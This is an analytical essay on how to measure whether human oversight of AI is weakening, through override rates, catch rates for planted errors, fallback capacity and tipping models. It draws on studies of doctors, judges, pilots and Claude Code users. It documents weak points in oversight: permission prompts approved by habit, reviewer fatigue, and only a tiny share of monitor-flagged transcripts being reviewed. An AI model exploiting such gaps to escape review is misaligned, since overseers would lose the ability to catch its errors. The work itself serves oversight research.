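The decision share rises whenever people hand work to AI, even if they check all of it. The override rate seems closer to human influence, because it measures how often people reject, change or stop what the AI does. If the loan officers at the hypothetical bank change 20 of 400 recommendations, their override rate is 5 percent. A fall to 1 percent could mean that the officers have lost influence or that the AI has improved.

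### One fall, two explanations

People override AI either because they catch an error or because they reject an output that was correct. Let e be the fraction of outputs that are wrong, c the fraction of those errors that people catch, and f the fraction of correct outputs that they override needlessly. The override rate is then

R = e·c + (1 − e)·f

The table uses assumed values.

| | AI errors (e) | Errors caught (c) | Needless overrides (f) | Override rate | Outputs with a missed error | Overrides that were right |
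|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 2.0% | 82% |
| Better AI | 2% | 80% | 2% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 45% |
| Weaker oversight | 10% | 27% | 1% | 3.6% | 7.3% | 75% |

The override rate falls to 3.6 percent whether oversight weakens or the AI improves, but 18 times as many errors get through when oversight weakens. Auditing the overrides would be even more misleading, because three quarters of them are right when oversight is weak and fewer than half are right when the AI is good. A good AI leaves few errors to catch, while people keep making needless overrides.

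In the formula, a change in the catch rate, c, changes the override rate by only that amount times the AI's error rate, e. If the AI is wrong once in ten outputs, a drop of 50 percentage points in the catch rate lowers the override rate by 5 points. If it is wrong once in a thousand, the same drop lowers the override rate by 0.05 points, too little to notice.

### Doctors who dismiss alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and wrong doses, and doctors can override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of warnings. Expert reviewers considered between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate.

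The override rate has little to do with the share of overrides that are appropriate. Two of the studies covered drug-interaction alerts in intensive care units between June 2016 and April 2017. Doctors overrode about 87 percent of the alerts in one study and 92 percent in the other, but reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in one and 82 percent appropriate in the other. Some of that gap may come from different criteria for what counted as appropriate.

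In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covers primary care, doctors overrode 60 percent of drug-interaction alerts, and 68.2 percent of a sample of overrides were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, they overrode 78.2 percent of alerts about drugs and kidney function, and only 29.4 percent of the sampled overrides were appropriate. If the samples were representative, doctors wrongly dismissed 19 percent of all alerts in the primary care study and 55 percent in the kidney study. That is almost three times as many, with an override rate only 30 percent higher. (The primary care sample came from the 62 providers who overrode the most, so the true gap may be larger or smaller.)

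A high override rate can also be appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* looked at 382 alerts of the types that doctors dismissed most often and found that only 7.3 percent were clinically relevant. A doctor who ignored all of them would have been right more than 92 percent of the time.

Fatigue can raise or lower the override rate. It raises the rate when a tired doctor clicks alerts away, but lowers it when a tired programmer clicks "approve" on an AI agent's permission requests. In the kidney study, prescribers with more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5 percent of them, compared with an average of 70 percent for the others. This fits alert fatigue, but the prescribers with more alerts may also have had different patients.

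### Judges who depart from risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), judges in one study followed the recommendations of a widely used score 70 percent of the time, so the override rate was 30 percent.

That figure doesn't measure how much the score influenced decisions, because a judge who would have released the defendant anyway also counts as following it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which a judge received the score and recommendation only in randomly selected cases, so the remaining cases showed how the judge decided without them. If, for example, decisions matched the recommendation in 65 percent of cases without it and 70 percent with it, the score would have changed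 few decisions despite the high rate of agreement.

Overrides also differ in quality. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better predictions than the algorithm. Others did worse, partly because they more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address was a weak predictor of later misconduct. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, a risk score would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, and judges prevented some of that harm by departing from it. An official who overrides a score has influence, but the override rate doesn't distinguish good judgment from prejudice.

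An average override rate also doesn't distinguish a group of moderate judges from a divided one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes two opposite tendencies. Automation bias makes people follow algorithms too readily, and algorithm aversion makes them prefer human judgment even when the algorithm is clearly more accurate. If half the judges drift toward one tendency and half drift equally far toward the other, the average override rate stays the same.

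### People who supervise AI agents

Claude Code prompts its users for permission before it takes many actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97 percent, so the override rate fell from 7 to 3 percent. The rate may have fallen because Claude proposed fewer bad commands, or because users stopped reading them. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written rules that approve certain commands in advance, so those commands no longer produced prompts that users could refuse. In August, Anthropic began replacing the prompts with an automatic check by default, so later override rates cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

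Users approve 97 percent of individual actions but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, so the override rate depends on which decisions are counted. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight begins even earlier, when they configure the agent and plan the work. For example, a developer who blocks access to the customer database on the first day doesn't need to override an attempt to delete it.

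People can also intervene more often while approving more actions without review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. Oversight would therefore appear to weaken with experience if an analyst counted only refused prompts, but to strengthen if they counted interruptions.

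Another possible explanation is that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more correction. Anyone who completed 750 sessions within five months of signing up is also an unusually heavy user. Many interruptions aren't corrections. In 32 percent of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help.

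Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture when they surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. In the survey, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, while 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Such approvals were almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 percent) as among the others (67 percent), and the difference could easily be chance. These are self-reports, but they suggest that care in one kind of oversight is a weak predictor of care in another.

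The best evidence that a falling override rate can be good news comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two figures together separate the two explanations better than the override rate alone, although Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

An override rate also covers only the AI work that people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's reports that automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. If reviewers disagreed with the AI in five of those 50, the override rate would be 10 percent, with a standard error of 4 points, and the rate would cover about one transcript in a million.

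### Planting errors to separate the causes

The simplest way to find out whether people catch errors is to plant some. The tester mixes outputs known to be wrong into the normal stream and counts how many the reviewers stop, which gives c. Outputs known to be correct give f in the same way. With both, the AI's error rate follows from the ordinary override rate:

e = (R − f)/(c − f)

For the two cases with an override rate of 3.6 percent, this gives 2 percent for the better AI, from (0.036 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), and 10 percent for the weaker oversight, from (0.036 − 0.01)/(0.27 − 0.01).

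In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. If 10 percent of the AI's outputs were wrong, reviewers like these would override 13.4 percent of all outputs, and two thirds of those overrides would be needless. Cutting the AI's error rate from 10 to 2 percent would lower the override rate only to 10.7 percent.

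Results for AI agents are worse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published this to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic check, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were low from the start.

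Medical studies often report a different number, the share of all cases in which AI advice misled someone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent). *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which presents its own AI model, puts the comparable harm at 0.2 percent. A more accurate AI lowers this number even if people follow it blindly, because only wrong advice can mislead them, so the lower figure doesn't show that the lung pathologists were more vigilant. Dividing by the number of cases in which the AI was wrong would remove this problem.

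The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes the same test for "rubber-stamping", in which overseers are sent examples they should flag to see whether they do. One commenter objects that this mostly tests for failures someone expected. The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29 percent of the smallest errors and 55 percent of the largest. As AI systems improve, their remaining errors will probably become harder to spot, so reviewers could keep catching 80 percent of last year's planted errors while missing most of this year's real ones. Testers can reduce this problem by planting copies of errors that reviewers recently missed, but only if someone later found those errors.

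The same reply's other objection, that institutions may not act on what their staff report, also applies to individuals. The experts in *EduPanel* revised 21 percent of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17 percent after seeing a correct output. The difference in how often they disagreed was much larger. The test at the bank should therefore continue until someone has stopped the loan, and the time this takes is worth recording.

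### How checking itself could tip

Is the catch rate part of any feedback loop? *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a reviewer who needs 27 minutes to check a whole draft and loses ten hours (600 minutes) if an error is missed. Full checking is then worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent (27/600) of drafts contain an error. When an AI system played the reviewer, it caught 32 percent of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. No people took part in that test, but its numbers can illustrate how human oversight might tip.

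Suppose reviewers judge the AI by the errors they find. Full checking catches 80 percent of errors, a quick look catches 32 percent, and reviewers switch to quick looks when they find errors in fewer than 4.5 percent of drafts. While the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, they find errors in 8 percent of drafts and keep checking fully. Once its error rate falls below 5.6 percent, they find errors in fewer than 4.5 percent and switch. They then find errors in under 2 percent, which makes the AI look better than it is. If the AI gets worse again, for example because the bank starts using it for more complicated loans, reviewers resume full checking only when its error rate exceeds 14 percent, because only then do quick looks find errors in more than 4.5 percent of drafts. Between 5.6 and 14 percent, reviewers may be doing full checks or quick looks, depending on which they were doing before.

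This is hysteresis, and the driver is an AI that gets better. A rule this abrupt would give no warning, but a group of reviewers with different thresholds would respond gradually. Let G(x) be the catch rate at which the group settles when it finds errors at the rate x, and suppose that

dc/dt = k(G(e·c) − c)

where k is how fast reviewers change their habits. A small deviation in c changes the errors found by e times as much, and G by e·G′ times as much, where G′ is the slope of G. The deviation therefore dies away at the rate k(1 − e·G′). If e·G′ is 0.5, recovery takes twice as long as it would without the feedback, and at 0.9 it takes ten times as long. At 1 the stable state disappears in a fold.

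The loop depends on missed errors staying hidden. If unpaid loans expose them within weeks, reviewers learn the AI's true error rate and the feedback mostly disappears. The loop should be strongest where mistakes take years to surface, or never do. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some described checking less after repeated successes, until a visible failure made them careful again. That is consistent with the loop, but nobody has measured G for real reviewers.

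### The five conditions

Both measures can now be set against the five conditions for a usable observable.

| Condition | Raw override rate | Catch rate for planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part in the feedback | Only through c, which it mixes with e and f | Probably, where missed errors stay hidden |
| Loads strongly on the critical direction | Weakly, and less as AI errors get rarer | Strongly, if planted errors resemble real ones |
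| Available often enough | Yes, from daily logs | Only if reviewers handle many cases |
| Visible or steady shocks | No, since every new model or setting moves it | Partly, since testers can date or choose a shock |
| Error independent of the level | No | No, but testers can plant more errors to compensate |

The raw override rate fails the second condition when it matters most. The variance of c adds about e² times its value to the variance of the override rate. If the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 6 percent, the variance of c has to grow 2.8-fold to keep that contribution the same. The sampling variance also falls by a factor of 2.5 as the override rate drops from 9.8 to 3.6 percent, so the series may fluctuate less as oversight approaches a tipping point.

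The bank can't plant enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If it plants 20 among the 400 recommendations that officers review each month, a catch rate of 80 percent has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the true catch rate fluctuates by 5 points, the sampling variance is more than three times the real variance, which is far too much for estimating autocorrelation. Reducing the sampling variance to a tenth of the real variance would take 640 planted errors a month. Planting that many would also change the officers' behavior, because people stay alert when an AI seems to be wrong all the time.

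### How fast vigilance returns

With so few planted errors, timing the recovery from a known disturbance makes more sense than inferring recovery time from ordinary fluctuations. Even then, the raw override rate can mislead. If a faulty update triples the AI's errors, overrides jump and then return to normal when the developer fixes the update, so their recovery time measures how long the fix took.

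The catch rate could have its own recovery time. A planted error normally measures vigilance without changing it much, so a test of recovery also needs an event that changes it, such as a publicized failure. Dissanayake and colleagues ran a laboratory study close to this design, in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code failed visibly, and some contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

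These results don't establish that vigilance lasts for a single task. Across the whole experiment of Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent, so 9 percent is far below their average rather than a return to it. The 11 tasks also came from only six people, and the defects varied widely in difficulty, with catch rates from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but it is too uncertain to give a recovery time. Asking people how vigilant they are would not help, since they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks in which they missed the defect.

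There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. Wu and colleagues found that 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. A single survey can't show whether those developers briefly became more careful after learning of a problem.

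A scare may also be the wrong disturbance to study. It pushes the catch rate above its resting level, and near a tipping point the return from above slows down too, so people would stay alert for longer after each scandal, which would look like good news. In the fold equation, large deviations also shrink at different rates depending on their direction. At λ = −0.04, a deviation of 0.2 away from the edge initially shrinks at a rate of 0.12, while an equally large one towards the edge shrinks at only 0.04. A lapse in vigilance should therefore show the slowing more clearly than a scare.

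Lapses happen naturally, for example when half the staff are on holiday. Suppose the bank has ten offices that each review 100 recommendations a week. Planting two errors per office would give 20 a week, or 2 percent of cases. That would be enough for the bank to see the catch rate fall from 80 to 40 percent in August and count the weeks until it returned. If that took three weeks one year and eight the next, with planted errors of the same difficulty, the officers would be recovering more slowly. The bank would have to run the tests at the same point in the working day, because the decline that Anthropic measured within a session is ordinary fatigue, which probably passes overnight. If the catch rate stayed low, the bank would still have to find out whether its officers had stopped looking or had forgotten how to assess a loan.

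## Would the capacity to work without AI show it?

The hypothetical bank could tell lost skill from lost vigilance by switching the AI off for a while, because its officers would then have to assess every application themselves. This test measures fallback capacity, which is how well people and institutions work without the AI.

### Why skill is only part of it

Suppose the AI fails for a month in which 1,000 applications arrive. The bank's ten officers have time for 80 each, but only six have accounts for the database of credit records, so they assess 480. They decide 90 percent of these correctly, or 432, so the bank's fallback capacity is 43 percent. Training those six to decide every application correctly would raise it only to 48 percent, while giving the other four officers accounts would raise it to 72 percent. If no rule sets out who may approve a loan without an AI score, the capacity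 is zero until someone writes one.

Equipment, procedures, staffing and skill also recover at different speeds. The bank can set up a login in a day and write a rule in a week, but hiring takes months and training a good loan officer may take years. The recovery time of the whole bank depends on whichever part is holding it back. If that time gets shorter, it may only be because the bank is now waiting for logins rather than for skilled staff.

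A test of today's staff can also miss a coming shortage of experts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that delegating work to AI threatens the apprenticeships that train new experts, because AI is likely to take over the tasks junior staff learn from. The bank's current officers could pass every test while the bank trains nobody to replace them.

### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the days without AI to test how doctors performed when it was withdrawn. In the three months before the software arrived, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that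 can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

AI may not have caused all of the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If doctors spent less time on each patient as a result, they would have found fewer adenomas even if AI had no effect on their skill. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times. The two centers with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Its search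 found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 27.2 percent after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI and was 36.3 percent after it was removed, but their patients had also changed, and after adjustment there was no clear difference from the start.

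Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to 23 percent.

The Polish decline also seems too fast to be explained by forgetting. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and it would be odd if they had lost a fifth of their ability in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors' vigilance fell rather than their skill, and their vigilance might recover within weeks.

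For some doctors, AI may even increase fallback capacity. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, though it compared only six people. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring because detection without AI held up over three years. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

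### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even though only two ever practiced with all the aids off. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that normally navigates, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

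When Casner and colleagues secretly made all the airspeed readings wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. A test of steering alone would have missed this weakness. But nobody had tested the same pilots before they used automation, so the study doesn't show how much skill they had lost.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and found that long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, also steered less precisely on a manual approach than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. This supports the idea that capacity depends on continued practice, although long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways.

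Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic maneuvers without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

### Taking AI away after ten minutes

Randomized experiments avoid many of these problems but cover much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In their first experiment, these participants solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout. The true effect was probably smaller, because the study excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion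 by copying its answers.

The second experiment used a test without AI to exclude people beforehand. The gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent, but was still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). The 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference may not be causal. It does fit a trial that Liu and colleagues cite, in which Bastani and colleagues found that AI help during practice worsened high-school students' later results, but a tutoring version did less harm.

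The AI group had probably missed some practice or become used to quick answers, since adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues didn't test how long the effect lasted. Like nearly all the studies of doctors and pilots, their study measured people's capacity at one moment, not how fast it returned after a loss.

### How lost practice could tip the balance

When people delegate more work to AI, they practice less and their capacity falls. This makes it harder to take the work back, so they delegate more. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop for a learner. If the share of tasks given to AI is fixed, skill settles at a single level. But if the learner delegates more whenever the AI does better, there are two stable outcomes, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. Small differences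 at the start can determine which one the learner reaches. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show what kinds of behavior are possible and have not fitted it to data.

Consider a workplace that has settled at some level of delegation between these extremes. Let d be a small deviation from that level and c a small deviation from the usual capacity. Then

d′ = −(d + kc)/τ_d

c′ = −(c + md)/τ_c

Here d′ and c′ are the rates at which delegation and capacity change. If capacity stays one point below normal, delegation ends up k points above normal. If delegation stays one point above normal, capacity ends up m points below normal. τ_d and τ_c are how long delegation and capacity take to adjust.

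Suppose delegation is one point above normal. Capacity then moves toward a level m points below normal, which would keep delegation km points above normal. If km is less than 1, the deviation shrinks with each trip around the loop. At km = 1, it no longer shrinks, and the system loses stability.

The recovery rates follow from looking for deviations that shrink as e^(−rt). Substituting this into both equations and multiplying them together gives

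(1 − rτ_d)(1 − rτ_c) = km

This quadratic has two solutions for r. The smaller one reaches zero at km = 1, and its inverse is the slow recovery time.

The Polish study gives a very rough estimate of m. After the software arrived, the doctors used it in 53 percent of examinations, and their detection rate without it fell by 21 percent of its earlier value. If AI caused the whole fall, and the fall was complete after three months, m is about 0.4. km would then reach 1 only if each percent of lost capacity raised delegation by 2.5 percentage points. In Poland, k was zero because whether the AI was on depended on the date. There is little evidence about k elsewhere. Park and colleagues cite a finding that less experienced programmers accept more of an AI assistant's suggestions, but it compares different people rather than following the same people as they lose skill.

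The time capacity takes to adjust is just as uncertain. The forgetting rates that Park and colleagues fitted correspond to about a year for colonoscopy and 42 years for airline pilots. They inferred the pilots' figure from the share who failed a test, assuming that nearly all would once have passed, rather than from a measured decline.

### What each measurement would show

For an illustration, assume that τ_d is one month and τ_c is 24 months.

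| km | Slow recovery time | Left of a delegation shock after 6 months | Left of a capacity shock after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 0.2% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 49 months | 2.1% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 249 months | 3.7% | 88% |

If the officers hand over extra cases during a busy month, more than 60 percent of that increase fades within a month and almost all of it within about four months, however close the system is to tipping. Capacity adjusts so slowly that a brief change barely affects it. At most about 4 percent of the shock fades slowly, and ordinary fluctuations would hide it, so an analyst who timed how quickly delegation returned to normal would conclude that the bank was fine.

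A shock to capacity, such as the sudden retirement of several experienced officers, is much more informative. At km = 0.9, 88 percent of the loss remains two years later. If k is 0.9 and m is 1, a loss of ten points of capacity raises delegation by about 8.5 points within five months, and delegation then falls as slowly as capacity recovers. The share of decisions made by AI can therefore reveal the slowing, but only after a disturbance to capacity. The shocks to adult prey in the model of Boerlijst and colleagues gave no warning for a similar reason.

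The same difference appears in ordinary fluctuations. If random shocks hit only delegation, its variance is 4 percent higher at km = 0.5 than at km = 0, and 36 percent higher at km = 0.9. If they hit only capacity, the variance of capacity is nearly double its value at km = 0 when km reaches 0.5, and 9.6 times that value when km reaches 0.9.

An AI outage mainly disturbs delegation, so how quickly people go back to using the AI is weak evidence about this loop. How well they work during the outage is better evidence, because it measures their capacity directly.

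### When capacity is the driver

The answer reverses if delegation itself has two stable levels. For example, people may delegate because their colleagues do, so an office where everyone works without AI and one where everyone uses it can both persist with equally skilled staff. Capacity can then drive the tipping, falling slowly as trained people retire until low delegation is no longer stable.

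The model of Park and colleagues includes such social pressure. If capability H stays fixed above the AI's capability K, a small increase in delegation dies away at the rate γ(H − K), where γ is how strongly people respond to the difference. But if delegation rises above γ(H − K)/δ, where δ is the strength of social pressure, it keeps growing until AI does everything. With assumed values of K = 0.6, γ = 1 per month and δ = 0.5 per month:

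| Human capability H | Recovery time of delegation | Delegation at which the office tips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.3 months | 60% |
| 0.70 | 10 months | 20% |
| 0.65 | 20 months | 10% |

Here the slowing appears in delegation, and a brief shock to delegation is enough to reveal it. Capacity just declines, with no slowing of its own. At H = 0.65, a busy month that pushes the AI's share above 10 percent would tip the office even though the stable state still exists. (The stable state does not vanish when H reaches K, as it would in a fold, but becomes unstable. The recovery rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance rather than its square root, so the warning comes earlier.)

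Delegation also recovers more slowly in Huang and Vishnoi's model as the AI's skill, θ, rises. Near the state with full skill, a small increase in delegation fades at a rate proportional to (1 − θ)², so raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes recovery 25 times slower.

This complicates Park and colleagues' suggestion to look for critical slowing down in measures of skill. In their model, a small loss of skill in a workplace that doesn't yet delegate recovers at the same speed however good the AI is. A measure of skill would show slowing only to the extent that disturbances in delegation affect skill. Neither model has a stable state with moderate delegation, so the equations for d and c apply only if something else, such as a rule that people must assess large loans, keeps delegation moderate.

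Since nobody knows which explanation fits a real workplace, it makes sense to track both delegation and capacity, and to record which of them each shock affected. If delegation takes longer to return to normal after each busy month while capacity recovers from losses as quickly as before, delegation probably has two stable levels of its own. If delegation returns quickly after busy months but each loss of capacity lasts longer than the one before, the loop between delegation and capacity is the more likely cause of the slowdown.

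### What it would take to measure capacity

Even aviation, which has simulators and regular testing, requires little practice in manual flying. EASA, the European aviation regulator, encourages airlines to include it in training and, when feasible, in normal flights, but decided that a binding directive was not warranted. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that the system monitoring their flights will flag a deviation both discourage practice. Most offices that use AI have no simulator, so withdrawing AI to test them means slower service and more mistakes for real customers. Announcing the test reduces the harm but also lets managers bring in extra staff, and the result then overstates what the office could do in a sudden outage.

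Measuring how quickly capacity recovers requires many such tests. Suppose the bank loses ten points of capacity and wants to know whether km is 0 or 0.5. With the assumed adjustment times, 7.8 points would still be missing after six months in one case and 8.7 in the other. At a capacity of around 80 percent, the bank would need about 8,400 test cases to make this difference twice the standard error, and it receives fewer applications than that in six months. After two years, the difference would be larger, and about 1,200 cases would be enough.

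By then the AI would have changed, since Park and colleagues' capability estimates rose steeply over about the same length of time. The problem is far worse near the tipping point, where recovery takes 249 months, or more than 20 years, so the loop could tip before anyone had finished timing a single recovery.

The bank could at least track the level of its capacity by choosing AI-free days at random, much as the Polish centers did. One working day in ten would give it about 100 cases a month, with a standard error of 4 percentage points for a month and a little over 1 point for a year. This would reveal a steady decline, but not a change in recovery time. Working without AI on those days would also change the capacity the bank was measuring. In simulations by Park and colleagues with K at 0.9, making people do 10 percent of tasks without AI raised their average capability from 0.16 to 0.22,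 and 20 percent raised it to 0.31.

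## Does averaging over sectors hide local tipping?

Few workplaces will test themselves as thoroughly as the hypothetical bank would have to, so most evidence about human influence will probably come from averages over whole sectors or countries. Such an average can hide local tipping, in which one sector tips while the rest stay as they were, because the stable sectors dilute the warning from that sector. If many sectors tip at different times, their jumps can add up to a smooth curve.

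### How an average dilutes the warning

Suppose an economy has 20 equally large sectors that fluctuate independently with the same variance v. The variance of their average is the sum of their variances divided by 20², which is 20v/400. One sector then nears a tipping point and recovers ten times as slowly, so its variance rises to 10v. The variance of the average becomes (19 + 10)v/400, a rise of only 45 percent. With 100 sectors, the rise would be 9 percent.

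Common shocks, such as a recession or the release of a better AI model, make this worse because they hit every sector and don't average out. If they cause half of each sector's variance, they account for 95 percent of the variance of the average. The slowing sector also takes longer to recover from these shocks, but its movements become less correlated with those of the other sectors. The covariance that common shocks produce between two sectors is proportional to 1/(α₁ + α₂), where α₁ and α₂ are their recovery rates, so a tenfold slowdown in one sector raises the covariance only 1.8-fold. The table shows the effect on the average, assuming monthly data and a normal recovery time of one month.

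| Part of each sector's variance due to common shocks | Rise in the variance of the average | Lag-1 autocorrelation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | from 0.37 to 0.55 |
| 20% | 16% | from 0.37 to 0.45 |
| 50% | 12% | from 0.37 to 0.43 |

In the last row, a 12 percent increase in the variance of the common shocks would raise the variance of the average just as much, even if no sector slowed down. The autocorrelation is no more useful, because its rise of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error, which is 0.08 even with ten years of monthly data.

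An analyst with separate figures for each sector can remove the common shocks by subtracting from each sector the average of the other 19. In the example with 50 percent, the slowing sector's remaining variance rises more than 16-fold, compared with tenfold without the subtraction. The rise is larger because the subtraction removes about 47 percent of the sector's variance before it slows down but only about 13 percent afterwards. Real sectors react differently to a recession, so some of the common shocks would remain.

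The level of an average can also hide tipping in one sector. If AI's share of decisions in one of the 20 sectors jumps from 30 to 90 percent, the average rises by only 3 points, which could look like ordinary growth in AI use. A national average is useful mainly when all sectors slow down together, because its variance then rises as much as theirs.

### How many jumps make a smooth curve

Suppose each sector tips when the pressure on it passes its own threshold. The pressure is λ + Jm, where λ is a driver that affects all sectors, such as the capability of AI, m is the fraction of sectors that have already tipped, and J is the coupling, or how strongly each sector feels the tipping of the others. The thresholds follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The fraction of thresholds below the current pressure is then

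m = Φ((λ + Jm − μ)/s)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

To see when m jumps, suppose a few extra sectors tip and raise m by a small amount ε. This adds Jε to the pressure, which pushes a further fraction (J/s)·φ(z)·ε of the sectors over their thresholds, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z = (λ + Jm − μ)/s. Successive rounds of tipping shrink and die out if (J/s)·φ(z) is below 1, and grow if it is above 1. The bell curve peaks at 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the aggregate can jump only if J/s exceeds √(2π), or about 2.5. With J = 1, it jumps at s = 0.3, where J/s is 3.3, and changes smoothly at s = 0.5, where J/s is 2.

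The table gives the percentage of sectors that have tipped, with an assumed mean threshold of μ = 1.

| λ | J = 0, s = 0.5 | J = 1, s = 0.5 | J = 1, s = 0.3, λ rising | J = 1, s = 0.3, λ falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 23% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 8% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 77% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 87% | 99% | 99% |

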